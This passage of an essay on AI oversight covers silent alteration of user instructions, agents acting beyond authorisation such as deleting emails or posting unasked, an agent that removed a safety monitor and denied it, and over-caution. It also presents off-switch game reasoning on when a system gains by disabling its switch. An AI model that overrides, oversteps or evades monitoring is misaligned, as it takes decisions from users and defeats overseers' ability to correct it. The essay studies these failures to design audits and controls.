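| The post only | 90 | 48 | 138 (69%) |
| The post and the model's verdict | 108 | 24 | 132 (66%) |

The model is right on 60% of these posts. If R is 15, reviewers must be more accurate than the model by over 1/15, or 6.7 percentage points, to justify a review. Reviewers who see only the post are 9 points more accurate, so the 200 reviews avert 18 errors, worth 270 reviews. Reviewers who also see the model's verdict are 6 points more accurate, so the same 200 reviews avert 12 errors, worth 180 reviews. A builder who measured reviewers on the posts alone and then displayed the verdict in the review tool would hand over posts even though the averted errors were worth less than the reviews.

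It is just as easy to underestimate h. When calculated from a log of past reviews in which the verdict was visible, h is 66%, which is too low for a tool that hides the verdict. A rejector trained on such a log will also underestimate the reviewers' accuracy, as will a language model whose prompt includes the log's accuracy figure.

An auditor can measure both figures by randomly assigning cases to reviewers who see the AI's answer and reviewers who don't, and getting the correct answers from an independent source. The auditor needs to report the results separately for cases the AI got right and cases it got wrong. Measuring the 3-point difference in overall accuracy to within 3 points would take about 1,900 cases in each group, but 80 of the AI's mistakes in each group are enough to show the drop from 48 to 24 corrections. The auditor can add extra cases that the AI is known to get wrong,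 then weight the results to match the normal mix of cases. There shouldn't be too many of these, because reviewers who notice that the AI is often wrong may become more suspicious than they are at work.

Hiding the AI's answer isn't always better. In the study by Shi and colleagues, both kinds of help raised people's accuracy on questions about bias and fairness by more than 30 points. A builder who wants the most right answers overall should choose whichever display produces more of them. But if the reviewer is there to catch serious mistakes by the AI, the number of corrections matters more, and hiding the answer is probably safer.

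One compromise is to record the reviewer's answer before revealing the AI's, as in the trivia tournaments and the pilot study of spinal reports. This takes more of the reviewer's time, but it provides both figures for every case. It also shows how often reviewers abandon a right answer and how often they fix a wrong one. If a reviewer answers "I don't know" before the reveal, the case can go to someone else. KIberblick reports that, for decisions with no single right answer, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin suggest having the agent ask for the person's view first or give the best argument for each option.

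Even a measurement of reviewers' accuracy without AI help can go out of date. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that long use of AI systems erodes the skills needed for oversight, because people get less practice at gathering evidence and questioning what they see. Their position paper draws on research into other kinds of automation and on early studies of AI, so the size of the effect on any particular review team is unknown. A builder can track it by giving reviewers a small random sample of cases without the AI's answer every few months, and lowering h if their accuracy falls.

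## Detecting when the model replaces the human's decision with its own

A reviewer's accuracy matters only if the reviewer's decision takes effect. Suppose a manager has agreed with a customer that payment is due within 90 days, and asks a model to draft the contract. The model would have recommended 30 days if nobody had specified a term. It can disagree openly by writing 90 days and adding a note in favour of 30, or it can refuse to draft the contract. Either way, the manager knows what the model has done and still makes the decision.

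Without telling her, the model could also write 30 days, or write 90 and add a clause that lets her company demand the money sooner. This is *silent alteration*. Or it could draft the contract correctly but then email it to the customer when she asked only for a draft, which is *acting beyond authorisation*. In both cases the model has made a decision that was hers to make, and she may not find out until the customer has signed.

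A change that the model announces does less damage, because the human can reverse it. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) catalogues eight ways in which models misreport documents, ranging from fully disclosed to invisible. In one invisible case, GPT-4o stated the opposite of a document's claim with no disclaimer, although it was told to report only what the document stated. Persuasion differs from both disclosed and invisible changes because the human still makes the choice, as the analysts did in Anthropic's randomised trial after the agent swayed them.

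A silent alteration may be a mistake rather than an override, as when a model writes 30 instead of 90. The auditor sees only the contract, which doesn't show why the model made the change, so finding an alteration and determining its cause are separate tasks.

### Silent alterations in workplace tasks

AlShikh (2026), in *I Know Better Than You*, gave 15 models 145 lawful, clear work orders from 12 business areas. The tasks included drafting negotiated payment terms, writing a personnel policy and updating an internal programming interface. A model passed if it wrote what the user requested. It could also disagree and still pass, as long as it kept its suggested changes clearly separate from the main draft. Weakening or changing the instruction without flagging the change counted as a silent override.

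| Model | Silent overrides | Share of 145 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62 | 42.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 43 | 29.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 20 | 13.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 18 | 12.4% |
| Average of the other 11 | about 6 | 4.5% |

The 13 models from other developers averaged 5.8%, against 36.2% for the two Claude models. The Claude rates count every scheduled prompt, including some that produced no result to score. Excluding those prompts raises the rates to 46.3% for Opus 5.5 and 35.8% for Fable 5.2, which implies about 11 and 25 missing results, respectively. An auditor who repeats the test should record why each result is missing, because a refusal leaves the decision with the user, while a failed connection isn't evidence about the model.

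The gap was widest in four fields:

| Field | Two Claude models | Other 13 models |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | 70.8% | 19.9% |
| Human resources | 66.7% | 5.1% |
| Healthcare operations | 65.4% | 5.9% |
| Finance and wealth management | 65.4% | 6.5% |

These percentages are consistent with 12 or 13 prompts per field, so roughly 67 of the Claude models' 105 overrides came from about a third of the prompts. On the remaining prompts, the override rates work out to about 20% for the Claude models and 4% for the others, a smaller but still large gap.

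AlShikh is chief technology officer and cofounder of Writer, which sells language models and agents to businesses and so competes with Anthropic for customers. The study's abstract doesn't mention human raters checking the scores, which matters because "weakened" is a matter of judgement. For example, raters could disagree about whether a contract is weaker if it contains the 90-day term plus a sentence advising legal review.

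If the scorer wrongly flagged a random 5% of faithful drafts, those errors would account for most of the 5.8% rate but little of the 36.2% rate. If it reacted to some habit of the Claude models, such as adding caveats, it could inflate the gap between the two rates. To rule this out, before running the test an auditor can list the terms each draft must contain, then have two people check a sample of drafts without knowing which model wrote them. Until then, the ranking is more trustworthy than the exact rates.

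### Acting beyond what the user authorised

An agent can exceed its authority without doing harm, which makes the fault easy to miss. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a user who asks an agent to suggest which emails she could archive or delete. The agent lists them, but also archives several threads and deletes some promotional emails. She loses nothing important, so the agent would pass a safety test that measured only harm.

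Their benchmark, AuthorizationBench, gives each task an "authorization contract" with three parts: the user's instruction, the criteria for completing the task, and the specific actions the instruction doesn't permit. In one task, an agent may diagnose a programming error and consult a forum, but may not post under the user's name. If it posts the user's code there and reports the right fix, it has completed the task but exceeded its authority. The test environment doesn't block the forbidden action, and the agent can always finish the task without it.

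Zhang and colleagues at Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of North Carolina built 286 such tasks from 44 documented cases. They ran four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort, in three *harnesses* (the software that connects a model to its tools). Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, both in the same harness.

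Claude Opus 5.5 scored the runs. A person labelled 100 of them without seeing its verdicts and agreed with it on 97, a kind of human check that AlShikh's abstract does not mention. The 19.2% figure does not estimate how often agents overstep in ordinary work, because the tasks recreate situations in which agents are known to have overstepped. It could also be too low for these tasks, since the scoring counts only the forbidden actions listed in each contract.

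The usual signs of good work did little to identify runs in which agents overstepped. Agents overstepped in 19.1% of the runs they completed, almost exactly the overall rate. More reasoning made no overall difference, as agents overstepped in 19.3% of runs at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. Defences against attackers would also miss much of the problem. In 87 pairs of tasks that differed only in the kind of pressure on the agent, agents overstepped in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressures and 17.6% when a planted message tried to mislead them.

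### Why frequent questions are not enough

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed 500,000 Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but warns that it may not stop at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions.

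The warning deserves more weight than the count, because the number of questions an agent asks doesn't show whether it asked about the right decisions. Two agents could each face 200 decisions, 20 of which belong to the user, and each ask 40 questions. If one raises 18 of the user's decisions and the other raises two, they still ask at the same rate. The reasons for stopping give a little more information. Claude classified 35% of Claude Code's stops as offering a choice between approaches and 11% as seeking approval before an action. But a record of the questions an agent asked doesn't show which others it should have asked.

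Interruptions are also a poor measure, because people interrupt only when they notice something. New users let Claude Code act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users, so they were still watching. But someone watching for a stalled or misdirected agent could easily miss one altered number in a long file.

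AuthorizationBench shows that agents can consult the user and still exceed their authority. Agents consulted the simulated user before finishing in 31.8% of runs. They overstepped in 14.0% of those runs and in 21.6% of the rest, and the association held after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for model, harness, effort and type of task. These figures also imply that about 23% of the runs in which agents overstepped included a question. The simulated user refused any forbidden action that an agent proposed, so in those runs the agent must have asked about something else, overstepped before it asked, or ignored the answer.

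The model that consulted the user most often did not always overstep least. Claude Sonnet 5 consulted the user in 45.6% of runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 8.3%, but on the paired tasks with ordinary pressures, Sonnet 5 overstepped in 25.1% of runs and Gemini in 21.6%.

An auditor can check whether an agent raises the right cases by drawing a random sample of finished sessions, including those in which the agent asked no questions. The users review the full record of what the agent did and mark the decisions they would have wanted to make themselves. The auditor then calculates the share of these decisions that the agent raised before acting, which is the recall component of the Ask-F1 score, measured on real work.

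### What else could produce the same act

AlShikh's title suggests that the models alter instructions because they rate their own judgement above the user's. The strongest evidence for this is what the Claude models wrote when AlShikh pushed back on 65 of their overrides over four turns. The models explicitly admitted substituting their own judgement in 75.4% of cases, and deflected, denied the edit or kept their caveats in 20.0%.

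An agent's admission that it broke a rule is weak evidence of why it did so, though. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) describes how Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, told the agent OpenClaw to suggest what to archive or delete in her inbox and to do nothing until she approved. The inbox was very large, and the software appears to have dropped the approval rule when it condensed the material to fit the model's working memory. The agent began deleting emails. When Yue asked whether it remembered the rule, it replied that it did and had violated it. Because her question had just restated the rule, the agent could have given the same reply whether it had ignored the rule or lost it.

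Caution learned in training could also explain much of AlShikh's result. Developers might well train a model to add safeguards in law, personnel, healthcare and finance, and a model with that habit could soften a contract without comparing itself with anyone. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* attributes silent overrides to alignment training, which is meant to make models behave acceptably. One of the eight behaviours the paper describes appears on uncertain claims about which the model has no confident belief, so a conviction that it knows better can hardly be the reason for that behaviour.

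Training can also limit a model's skills. *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (Pearl, 2026) reports that users accused Claude of sabotaging their machine-learning research. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company doesn't degrade such answers when Claude is in use, but that it had limited some of Fable 5.2's AI research skills in training. A user who gets a poor draft may not be able to tell whether the model couldn't do part of the job or wouldn't.

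Models also alter work through plain error, without preferring a different result. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, tested 19 models on long editing jobs in 52 professional fields and found that even the leading ones degraded the documents. Error probably doesn't explain the gap AlShikh found, because there is no obvious reason for two of Anthropic's most capable models to make six times as many errors as the average of the other 13. It could explain many of the alterations those 13 made.

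An agent may also act on permission that has changed since it last checked. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of a purchasing agent with a $20,000 limit. Its owner cuts the limit to $10,000 during several days of negotiation, but the agent checked its authority only at the start and commits to more than $10,000.

Finally, a model's surroundings can change how often it oversteps, even when its abilities stay the same. *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (2026) tested three open-weight models in a harness that encouraged them to persist. They broke the rules in 51.4% of episodes when left alone and in 25.0% when a user asked them why they were doing things. In AuthorizationBench, GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in 13.5% of runs in OpenAI's harness and 18.9% in Anthropic's. Changing the harness probably did not make the model judge its users less competent.

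### Varying the person's expertise

Each explanation predicts that a different change would reduce the alterations:

| Explanation | Change that should reduce alterations |
|---|---|
| Belief in superior competence | Evidence that this person is better at this kind of decision |
| Caution learned in training | A less sensitive subject |
| Lost instruction | Repeating the instruction just before the model acts |
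| Misread request | Plainer wording |
| Pressure to finish | Permission to stop with the task incomplete |

The auditor should first check whether the instruction was lost, because the logs can show this if they contain the exact text that went into the model at each step. If the instruction was still there, the auditor should next check whether the model registered it. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) separates noticing from obeying by asking the model, in an added message, whether a request conflicts with an earlier instruction or whether a finished response violated one. For the contract, the auditor could copy the conversation and ask, "What payment term did the user specify?" Yue's case shows why the question must not contain the answer.

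The test of competence keeps the instruction identical, word for word, and changes only the description of the person who gave it. Every version should state that this person has the final say on payment terms, or the model may take a junior title to mean that someone else decides. Suppose three models silently alter the term at these rates:

| Person giving the instruction | Model A | Model B | Model C |
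|---|---|---|---|
| New assistant | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Contracts lawyer with a good record on such terms | 15% | 38% | 15% |
| Heart surgeon | 39% | 39% | 16% |

Model A makes fewer changes only when the person knows the subject, as expected if it compares its competence with theirs. Model B makes nearly as many changes whoever the person is, which could reflect caution, a misreading or some other cause. Model C makes fewer changes for anyone with an impressive title, even one unrelated to contracts. Without the surgeon, Models A and C would look the same. The lawyer's description should also include a record of past decisions, because a title alone can change how much a model trusts a source.

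Model B may also have ignored the descriptions of the three people and therefore believe itself better than all of them. To check this, the auditor should ask the model, in separate conversations, how likely each person is to choose a suitable term and how likely the model itself is to do so. If the model rates the lawyer well above itself and still alters her instruction 38% of the time, it is unlikely to be doing so because it believes itself better.

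Model A's result isn't conclusive either, because training may have taught it to be less cautious with lawyers on legal matters. The direction of the change helps separate these explanations. The auditor first asks the model what term it would choose with no instruction. *The Pushback Paradox* (2026) starts similarly, by measuring how far one user instruction moves a model from the action it would have preferred. The auditor then picks cases in which the human's instruction is more cautious than the model's choice, such as a 14-day term where the model would have recommended 60. A model that trusts its own judgement over a new assistant's should lengthen the term, while a merely cautious model has no reason to change it. Random mistakes should lengthen some terms and shorten others.

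An auditor could build the cases the way Zhang and colleagues built their paired tasks, which changed either the harm an action would cause or the kind of pressure on the agent and kept the rest of the contract's structure. The auditor could also vary expertise. An auditor needs about 80 separate prompts for each description to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in alterations from 40% to 20%. For a model that alters only 6% of instructions, detecting a fall to 3% takes about 750 prompts per description, so the check is most practical on models that alter instructions often.

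If the model makes fewer alterations when it sees a relevant record, the builder can supply the overseers' real records and test again. If the model keeps making them no matter who gives the instruction, better information about the overseers won't stop it. The builder then needs a check outside the model before anything reaches the customer. This check should compare every term of the instruction with the finished draft, and every logged action with what the user allowed.

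## Deciding when competence should not settle who decides

Most tests so far treat the human only as an expert. Developers also have to decide what a system should do when an overseer orders it to stop and it estimates that the overseer is wrong. One view is that the system should obey only if doing so is likely to improve the result, and the other is that it should obey regardless of its estimate.

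### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) puts the first view into mathematical form. A robot is considering an action but doesn't know how much it would help or harm a particular human. It can act without giving her a say, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or announce the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's only goal is to get the best result for her.

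Suppose the robot estimates a 90% chance that the action is worth +10 to her and a 10% chance that it is worth −20. Acting at once is worth 9 − 2 = 7 on average. If the robot waits and she never makes a mistake, she allows the good action and stops the bad one, so waiting is worth 9.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for the human to decide is never worse than the robot's other options if she is rational, meaning that she allows the action exactly when it is good for her. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, so even a robot that is 99.9% sure should wait. The proof depends on her choice carrying information about whether the action is good. If lightning controlled the switch instead, it would stop good and bad actions equally often, and waiting for it could only make the outcome worse.

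Real people make mistakes. If she gives the wrong verdict with probability e, waiting is worth 9(1 − e) − 2e, or 9 − 11e. That beats 7 as long as e is below about 18%. The limit falls quickly as the robot becomes more confident:

| Robot's estimate of the chance of harm | Value of acting | Value of waiting | Waits if she errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 9 − 11e | 18% of the time |
| 2% | 9.4 | 9.8 − 10.2e | 4% of the time |
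| 0% | 10 | 10 − 10e | never gains by waiting |

Suppose the true chance of harm is 10% and she is wrong 10% of the time. Waiting is then worth 7.9 and acting 7. But if the robot estimates the chance of harm at 2%, it calculates 8.8 for waiting and 9.4 for acting, so it acts. Overconfidence removes the reason to defer, and language models tend to be most overconfident on hard tasks, where they make the most mistakes.

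In the game, if stopping a good action were as harmful as allowing a bad one, the robot should wait whenever the human's error rate was below its own. This is the same as the comparative rule when review takes no time or effort.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also derive a formula for a robot whose estimate of the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting is then

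σ² × r − |μ| × c

where c is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess, and r is the average rate at which her chance of allowing the action rises as the action gets better. The second term is what the robot would lose if she overruled it at random. The first is what her judgement adds, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty.

In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty, which a builder might add so that the robot always waits, made it more likely to wait but less useful. The loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from.

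The argument also gives no reason to defer to someone who can't judge the action. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that takes an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The toddler is unlikely to understand a problem with the car's driving, so offering the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

### What an obedient system gives up

The off-switch game covers only whether a robot lets a human switch it off. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) extend the question to orders of every kind. In their model, a human gives the robot an order at each step, and the robot chooses whether to follow it. The human knows what she wants but sometimes gives the wrong order, and the robot has to infer what she wants from her orders.

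"Should Robots be Obedient?" defines a robot's *autonomy advantage* as the extra value it produces compared with following every order. A robot that always obeys therefore has an advantage of zero. The paper proves that the best possible robot never does worse than an obedient one on average, and that it obeys every order only if the human is rational. The more mistakes the human makes, the more such a robot eventually gains by disobeying, although it also takes longer to learn what she wants.

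In a hypothetical warehouse, 10 of every 100 orders a manager gives are mistakes, such as an order to stack heavy crates on light ones. A robot that always obeys does the right thing 90 times. A second robot, which has inferred that she wants to avoid breakages, corrects eight of the ten mistakes but wrongly disobeys two good orders, so it does the right thing 96 times.

The proof assumes that the robot's model can represent everything the manager might care about. Suppose she sometimes wants a heavy crate on top because it leaves first the next morning, but the robot's model includes only weight and not departure times. The robot then treats those orders as slips too. If it corrects the same eight slips but disobeys 15 good orders, it does the right thing only 83 times, and the manager would be better off with the obedient robot.

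Milli and colleagues found the same problem in simulations. Robots whose models left out features that mattered to the human disobeyed too often, and some did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose models included irrelevant features obeyed more often than they needed to but still did better than the robot that always obeyed.

They propose a trial period to catch such faults. In their simulation, the robot obeys its first ten orders regardless of its own estimates. For each order, it finds the preferences that would best explain that order alone, then checks whether it would have followed the order given those preferences. Nearly every order should pass, because a single sensible order usually fits some set of preferences. If too many fail, the robot's model is probably missing something, and the robot continues to obey. This robot did better than one that skipped the check when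 the model was missing features, and just as well when it wasn't.

The trial can miss a feature that seldom matters. If the manager gives her first ten orders in summer, those orders won't show that she keeps some crates away from the door in winter because their contents could freeze. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that designers should make them err towards obedience until then.

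### When one party knows something the other doesn't

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot that knew exactly what the human wanted could still need an off switch, because the robot and the human may have different information about the world. A robot that lacks one key fact may choose something the human knows to be disastrous.

Private information can also remove the reason to defer. Suppose an agent that maintains servers wants to restart one during working hours. Only the agent has read a log showing that a fault will destroy data unless the server is restarted, so the restart is worth +10. The engineer on duty sees only that customers are using the server, so she would expect the restart to do more harm than good and veto it. Deferring to her is therefore worth 0, even though she is perfectly rational. The proof for the off-switch game doesn't cover this case because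 it assumes that she knows what the action is worth.

The obvious remedy is to show her the log. If she can read it before the fault does any damage, the agent gets the right decision without overriding her. This fails when she has no time to check the evidence or can't understand it, which could happen more often as systems become more capable. The agent's private information favours an override most in these cases, but nobody else can check whether the override is justified. An agent that had misread the log would make the same claim with the same urgency.

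### When the system expects to learn nothing more

In the off-switch game, the human is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that a robot with another source might disable the switch, learn from that source, and decide for itself. In the first example, waiting for a human who errs 10% of the time is worth 7.9. If the robot can run its own test that errs only 5% of the time, disabling the switch and relying on the test is worth 8.45.

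A system that has already learned everything it expects to learn from people has no reason of this kind to let them stop it. AI safety researchers call this the problem of *fully updated deference*. It can arise even when the system is unsure that it is right. The system might see a 10% chance of harm, but if it estimates that the human's verdict would carry no information about whether the action is harmful, waiting can't be worth more than the 7 it gets by acting. Making the system more uncertain about the action doesn't help, because the verdict would still tell it nothing new.

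If the system has learned correctly, its overrides may do little harm. But the warehouse robot could watch the manager for years without ever considering departure times. It would grow more confident with every order until it had no reason to accept correction, even though it was still wrong.

### Why a self-assessment cannot justify an override

All these calculations use the system's own estimates, so they can fail when those estimates are wrong. Imagine 1,000 occasions on which AI systems are 99% sure that an order to stop is a mistake. On 900 of them, the system is sound and is right 99% of the time. On the other 100, the system has an undetected flaw and is right only 40% of the time, but it is just as confident. Overriding the order gains 1 point if the system is right and loses 20 if it is wrong.

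Every system calculates that overriding will gain 0.79 points on average. But the 1,000 overrides, of which 931 are right and 69 are wrong, lose a total of 449 points. The flawed systems make 60 of the 69 mistakes, and they can't tell from their own confidence that they are flawed.

The true mixture is probably worse, because a flawed system is likely to disagree with its overseers more often than a sound one. If the flawed systems disagree five times as often, they account for 500 of 1,400 disagreements, and 22% of all overrides are wrong. Requiring 99.9% confidence instead of 99% may not help much, since it could block the sound systems' doubtful overrides and still allow the flawed systems' confident ones.

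Calibration against past results can correct a system that misjudges its accuracy, provided that people supply the right answers. If a system with the wrong aim grades its own results, it will judge that it has done well, and calibration won't correct it. This is the main argument for a rule that depends on what people have been able to check and ignores the system's self-assessment.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

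Anthropic uses this argument in *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values and behaviour it wants its Claude models to have. In it, Askell and Carlsmith ask Claude not to undermine legitimate human oversight "even if Claude is confident in its reasoning". Their reason is that people can't yet verify whether an AI's values and capabilities are good enough to trust its judgement over a given set of actions. Until they can, the AI should defer to people on those matters, or at least not resist their final decision.

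Askell and Carlsmith compare four possibilities:

| | Model accepts correction | Model resists correction |
|---|---|---|
| Model has good values | Little lost | Probably no catastrophe, but only by luck |
| Model has bad values | People can avert disaster | Possible catastrophe |

Suppose p is the chance that a model's values or judgement are seriously flawed, D is the harm a flawed model does by resisting correction, and c is the value a sound model loses by accepting it. Accepting correction is the better policy if p × D exceeds (1 − p) × c. If D is 100 times c, this holds when p is above about 1%. The argument depends on c being small, and Askell and Carlsmith expect few cases in which accepting correction would be catastrophic for a model with good values.

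Askell and Carlsmith's reasons for caution apply even if Claude is at least as competent as a person. They imagine Claude finding evidence, partway through a task, that the business using it is committing massive fraud. Claude may not know whether there is an innocent explanation or whether someone is already investigating. It often can't verify the evidence or consult a colleague, and someone may have planted the evidence to provoke it. Copies of Claude could also repeat the same error across many conversations. They therefore want Claude to raise concerns or decline to continue rather than act on its own.

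They also ask Claude to value this kind of safety for its own sake, so that it doesn't depend on Claude accepting their argument. This is a possible answer to the problem of fully updated deference, where a system that accepts correction only to learn something loses its reason to accept it once it expects to learn nothing. Valuing not undermining oversight for its own sake gives the system a reason that doesn't depend on what it expects to learn.

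OpenAI takes a similar position in its Model Spec, the public document on how its GPT models should behave. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that benefiting humanity is OpenAI's own goal, not one it wants its models to pursue autonomously. The October 29, 2026 version of the Model Spec adds a principle on supporting human oversight and correction, which no instruction in a conversation can override. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), GPT must remain correctable. Its judgement may be wrong even when it is confident, and doesn't take precedence over the legitimate decisions of the people responsible for governing it.

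The principle requires GPT to cooperate when authorised people monitor, evaluate, correct, replace or shut it down, and to obey orders to pause or stop. GPT may not hide relevant information from them or evade monitoring, directly or indirectly. The principle also covers human control of future models. If GPT disagrees with a decision, it should object through proper channels where they exist. According to 日本時事新聞, the August version already instructed models not to aim to avoid shutdown, but had no separate principle on cooperating with oversight.

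The new Spec also limits how far GPT may act on its predictions of what people want. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the Spec's warning against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". GPT can point out that a user may regret sending an angry email, but it may not treat its prediction of her later view as a decision she has already made. The same approach applies to instructions from developers and OpenAI. Under this rule, a fully updated system may not override people on the grounds that they would agree if they thought about it for longer.

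Both documents describe what the companies intend, but models can behave differently. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. A week before updating the Spec, OpenAI said that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it. Models also sometimes change users' requests without telling them, so a builder can't rely on a written rule alone.

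### Objections and replies

#### Following people who are wrong

Deferring loses value whenever an overseer stops a good action. In the first example, an overseer who wrongly stops 10% of good actions reduces the result by 0.9 points per proposed action. A builder can measure this loss and reduce it, for example by giving overseers better information or a second opinion. The harm from a flaw that nobody has found is much harder to measure in advance.

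Deferring to human oversight could sometimes have terrible consequences. Under Askell and Carlsmith's rules, Claude should not undermine appropriate oversight even to prevent someone else's attack with biological weapons. They call such implications unattractive, but accept them because they want these limits to be predictable and reliable. Anyone who thinks such cases will be common, or that a model could recognise them reliably, has good reason to reject the rule.

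#### Objecting without overriding

A system that did whatever its overseers wanted would be only as good as they are. Askell and Carlsmith therefore consider complete submission dangerous, and want Claude to behave like a conscientious objector. Claude can refuse to take part in something it finds abhorrent and say why, but it may not lie, sabotage the work or resist when an appropriate person tries to stop it.

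The rule therefore treats an order to stop differently from an order to act. This makes sense because stopping usually leaves people free to change their minds later. But abandoning a task halfway can do more harm than finishing it. Askell and Carlsmith give the example of a surgeon, who should decline an operation beforehand instead of stopping partway through. A builder can reduce this problem by defining "stop" as reaching a safe state, so that a self-driving car pulls over instead of cutting its engine on a motorway.

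Objections can also recover some of the value that deference loses. If hearing the system's reasons cuts the human's error rate from 10% to 5%, the value of waiting rises from 7.9 to 8.45. But a mistaken system can also be persuasive, and the agent's arguments strongly swayed analysts in Anthropic's randomised trial. An objection should therefore give overseers evidence they can check, and an auditor should count how often objections turn right decisions into wrong ones.

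#### Deciding who counts as an overseer

Both companies ask for deference only to legitimate authority. Askell and Carlsmith say, for instance, that Claude owes no deference to people who have stolen the model, or to a group inside Anthropic that bypasses the company's official decision-making. But the system must then judge whether its overseers are legitimate, and a flawed system could conclude that they are illegitimate as easily as it could conclude that they are wrong.

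Designers can make a system rely less on its own judgement of competence by deciding in advance who may stop it and how those people prove their identity. Milli and colleagues argue that a self-driving car should let its owner take over if it is going too fast in snow, but should not let a child switch to manual driving by accident. If the car's designers settle who has that authority before the journey starts, the car can hand control to the owner and refuse the child without comparing its driving with theirs.

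Some people will still present valid credentials that they have stolen. Askell and Carlsmith keep certain absolute limits on Claude's behaviour even when its legitimate overseers have lost control, which at least restricts the consequences of a mistaken judgement about legitimacy.

### Dividing decisions in practice

Even with a strict rule on oversight, competence can settle who makes most everyday decisions. If overseers measure both parties' competence and assign a type of case to the system, it has their permission to decide those cases, which they can withdraw. The danger arises when the system makes the comparison itself and treats the result as permission. Askell and Carlsmith expect to extend Claude's autonomy as trust grows, but they don't specify how much evidence that would take. Until someone does, a builder can divide decisions by how easily people can undo them, how much is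 at stake, and whether anyone outside the system has measured its competence.

The first example shows why reversibility matters. If people can undo most of the harm, so that a bad outcome loses 2 points instead of 20, acting is worth 8.8 points. Waiting for the human is then better only if the human errs less than about 2% of the time. If the harm is permanent and loses 200 points, acting is worth −11, so doing nothing is better than acting. Waiting is worth 9 − 29e, where e is the human's error rate. This is better than doing nothing as long as the human errs less than 31% of the time, so even a fairly unreliable human is worth asking about an irreversible action.

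| Decision | Competence measured from outside | Competence not measured |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to undo and low stakes | Use the comparative rule | System acts within narrow limits, and people review a random sample |
| Hard to undo or high stakes | System recommends, and a human authorises | Human decides, and the system may advise |
| Order to stop, correct or replace the system | System complies and may object | System complies and may object |

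Hiding a post until someone hears an appeal belongs in the first row, and sending a contract to a customer belongs in the second. Deleting a post about an election is harder to place, because the platform can restore the post but can't recover the readers it would have had before the vote. The stakes also need to include the effects of a mistake across every copy of the system. A $5 mistake seems minor, but it costs $500,000 if the same model makes it in 100,000 conversations.

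A system's competence counts as measured only if someone else has scored it on recent cases of the same kind, using independent correct answers. The sample should include cases in which the system and the human disagreed, because an override would affect only those. A high score on moderation doesn't qualify the same model to pay invoices. Accuracy also doesn't show that a system stays within its authority, so that needs a separate test.

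These measurements are of little use if the system behaves better when it detects a test. Under the new Model Spec, GPT should treat the side effects of its actions as real even when a task looks like a simulation or an evaluation. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI wants this because people can measure safety properly only if the model behaves consistently in training, testing and use. Overseers can check for consistency by comparing test results with a random sample of the system's ordinary work.

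The system should not choose which row of the table applies, because that would be another self-assessment. The builder can instead list in advance the actions that are hard to undo, such as payments, deletions and messages to customers, and have software outside the model block them until a human approves. Orders to stop should also be enforced from outside the model, with a switch that cuts off the system's access to its tools whether or not the system cooperates.
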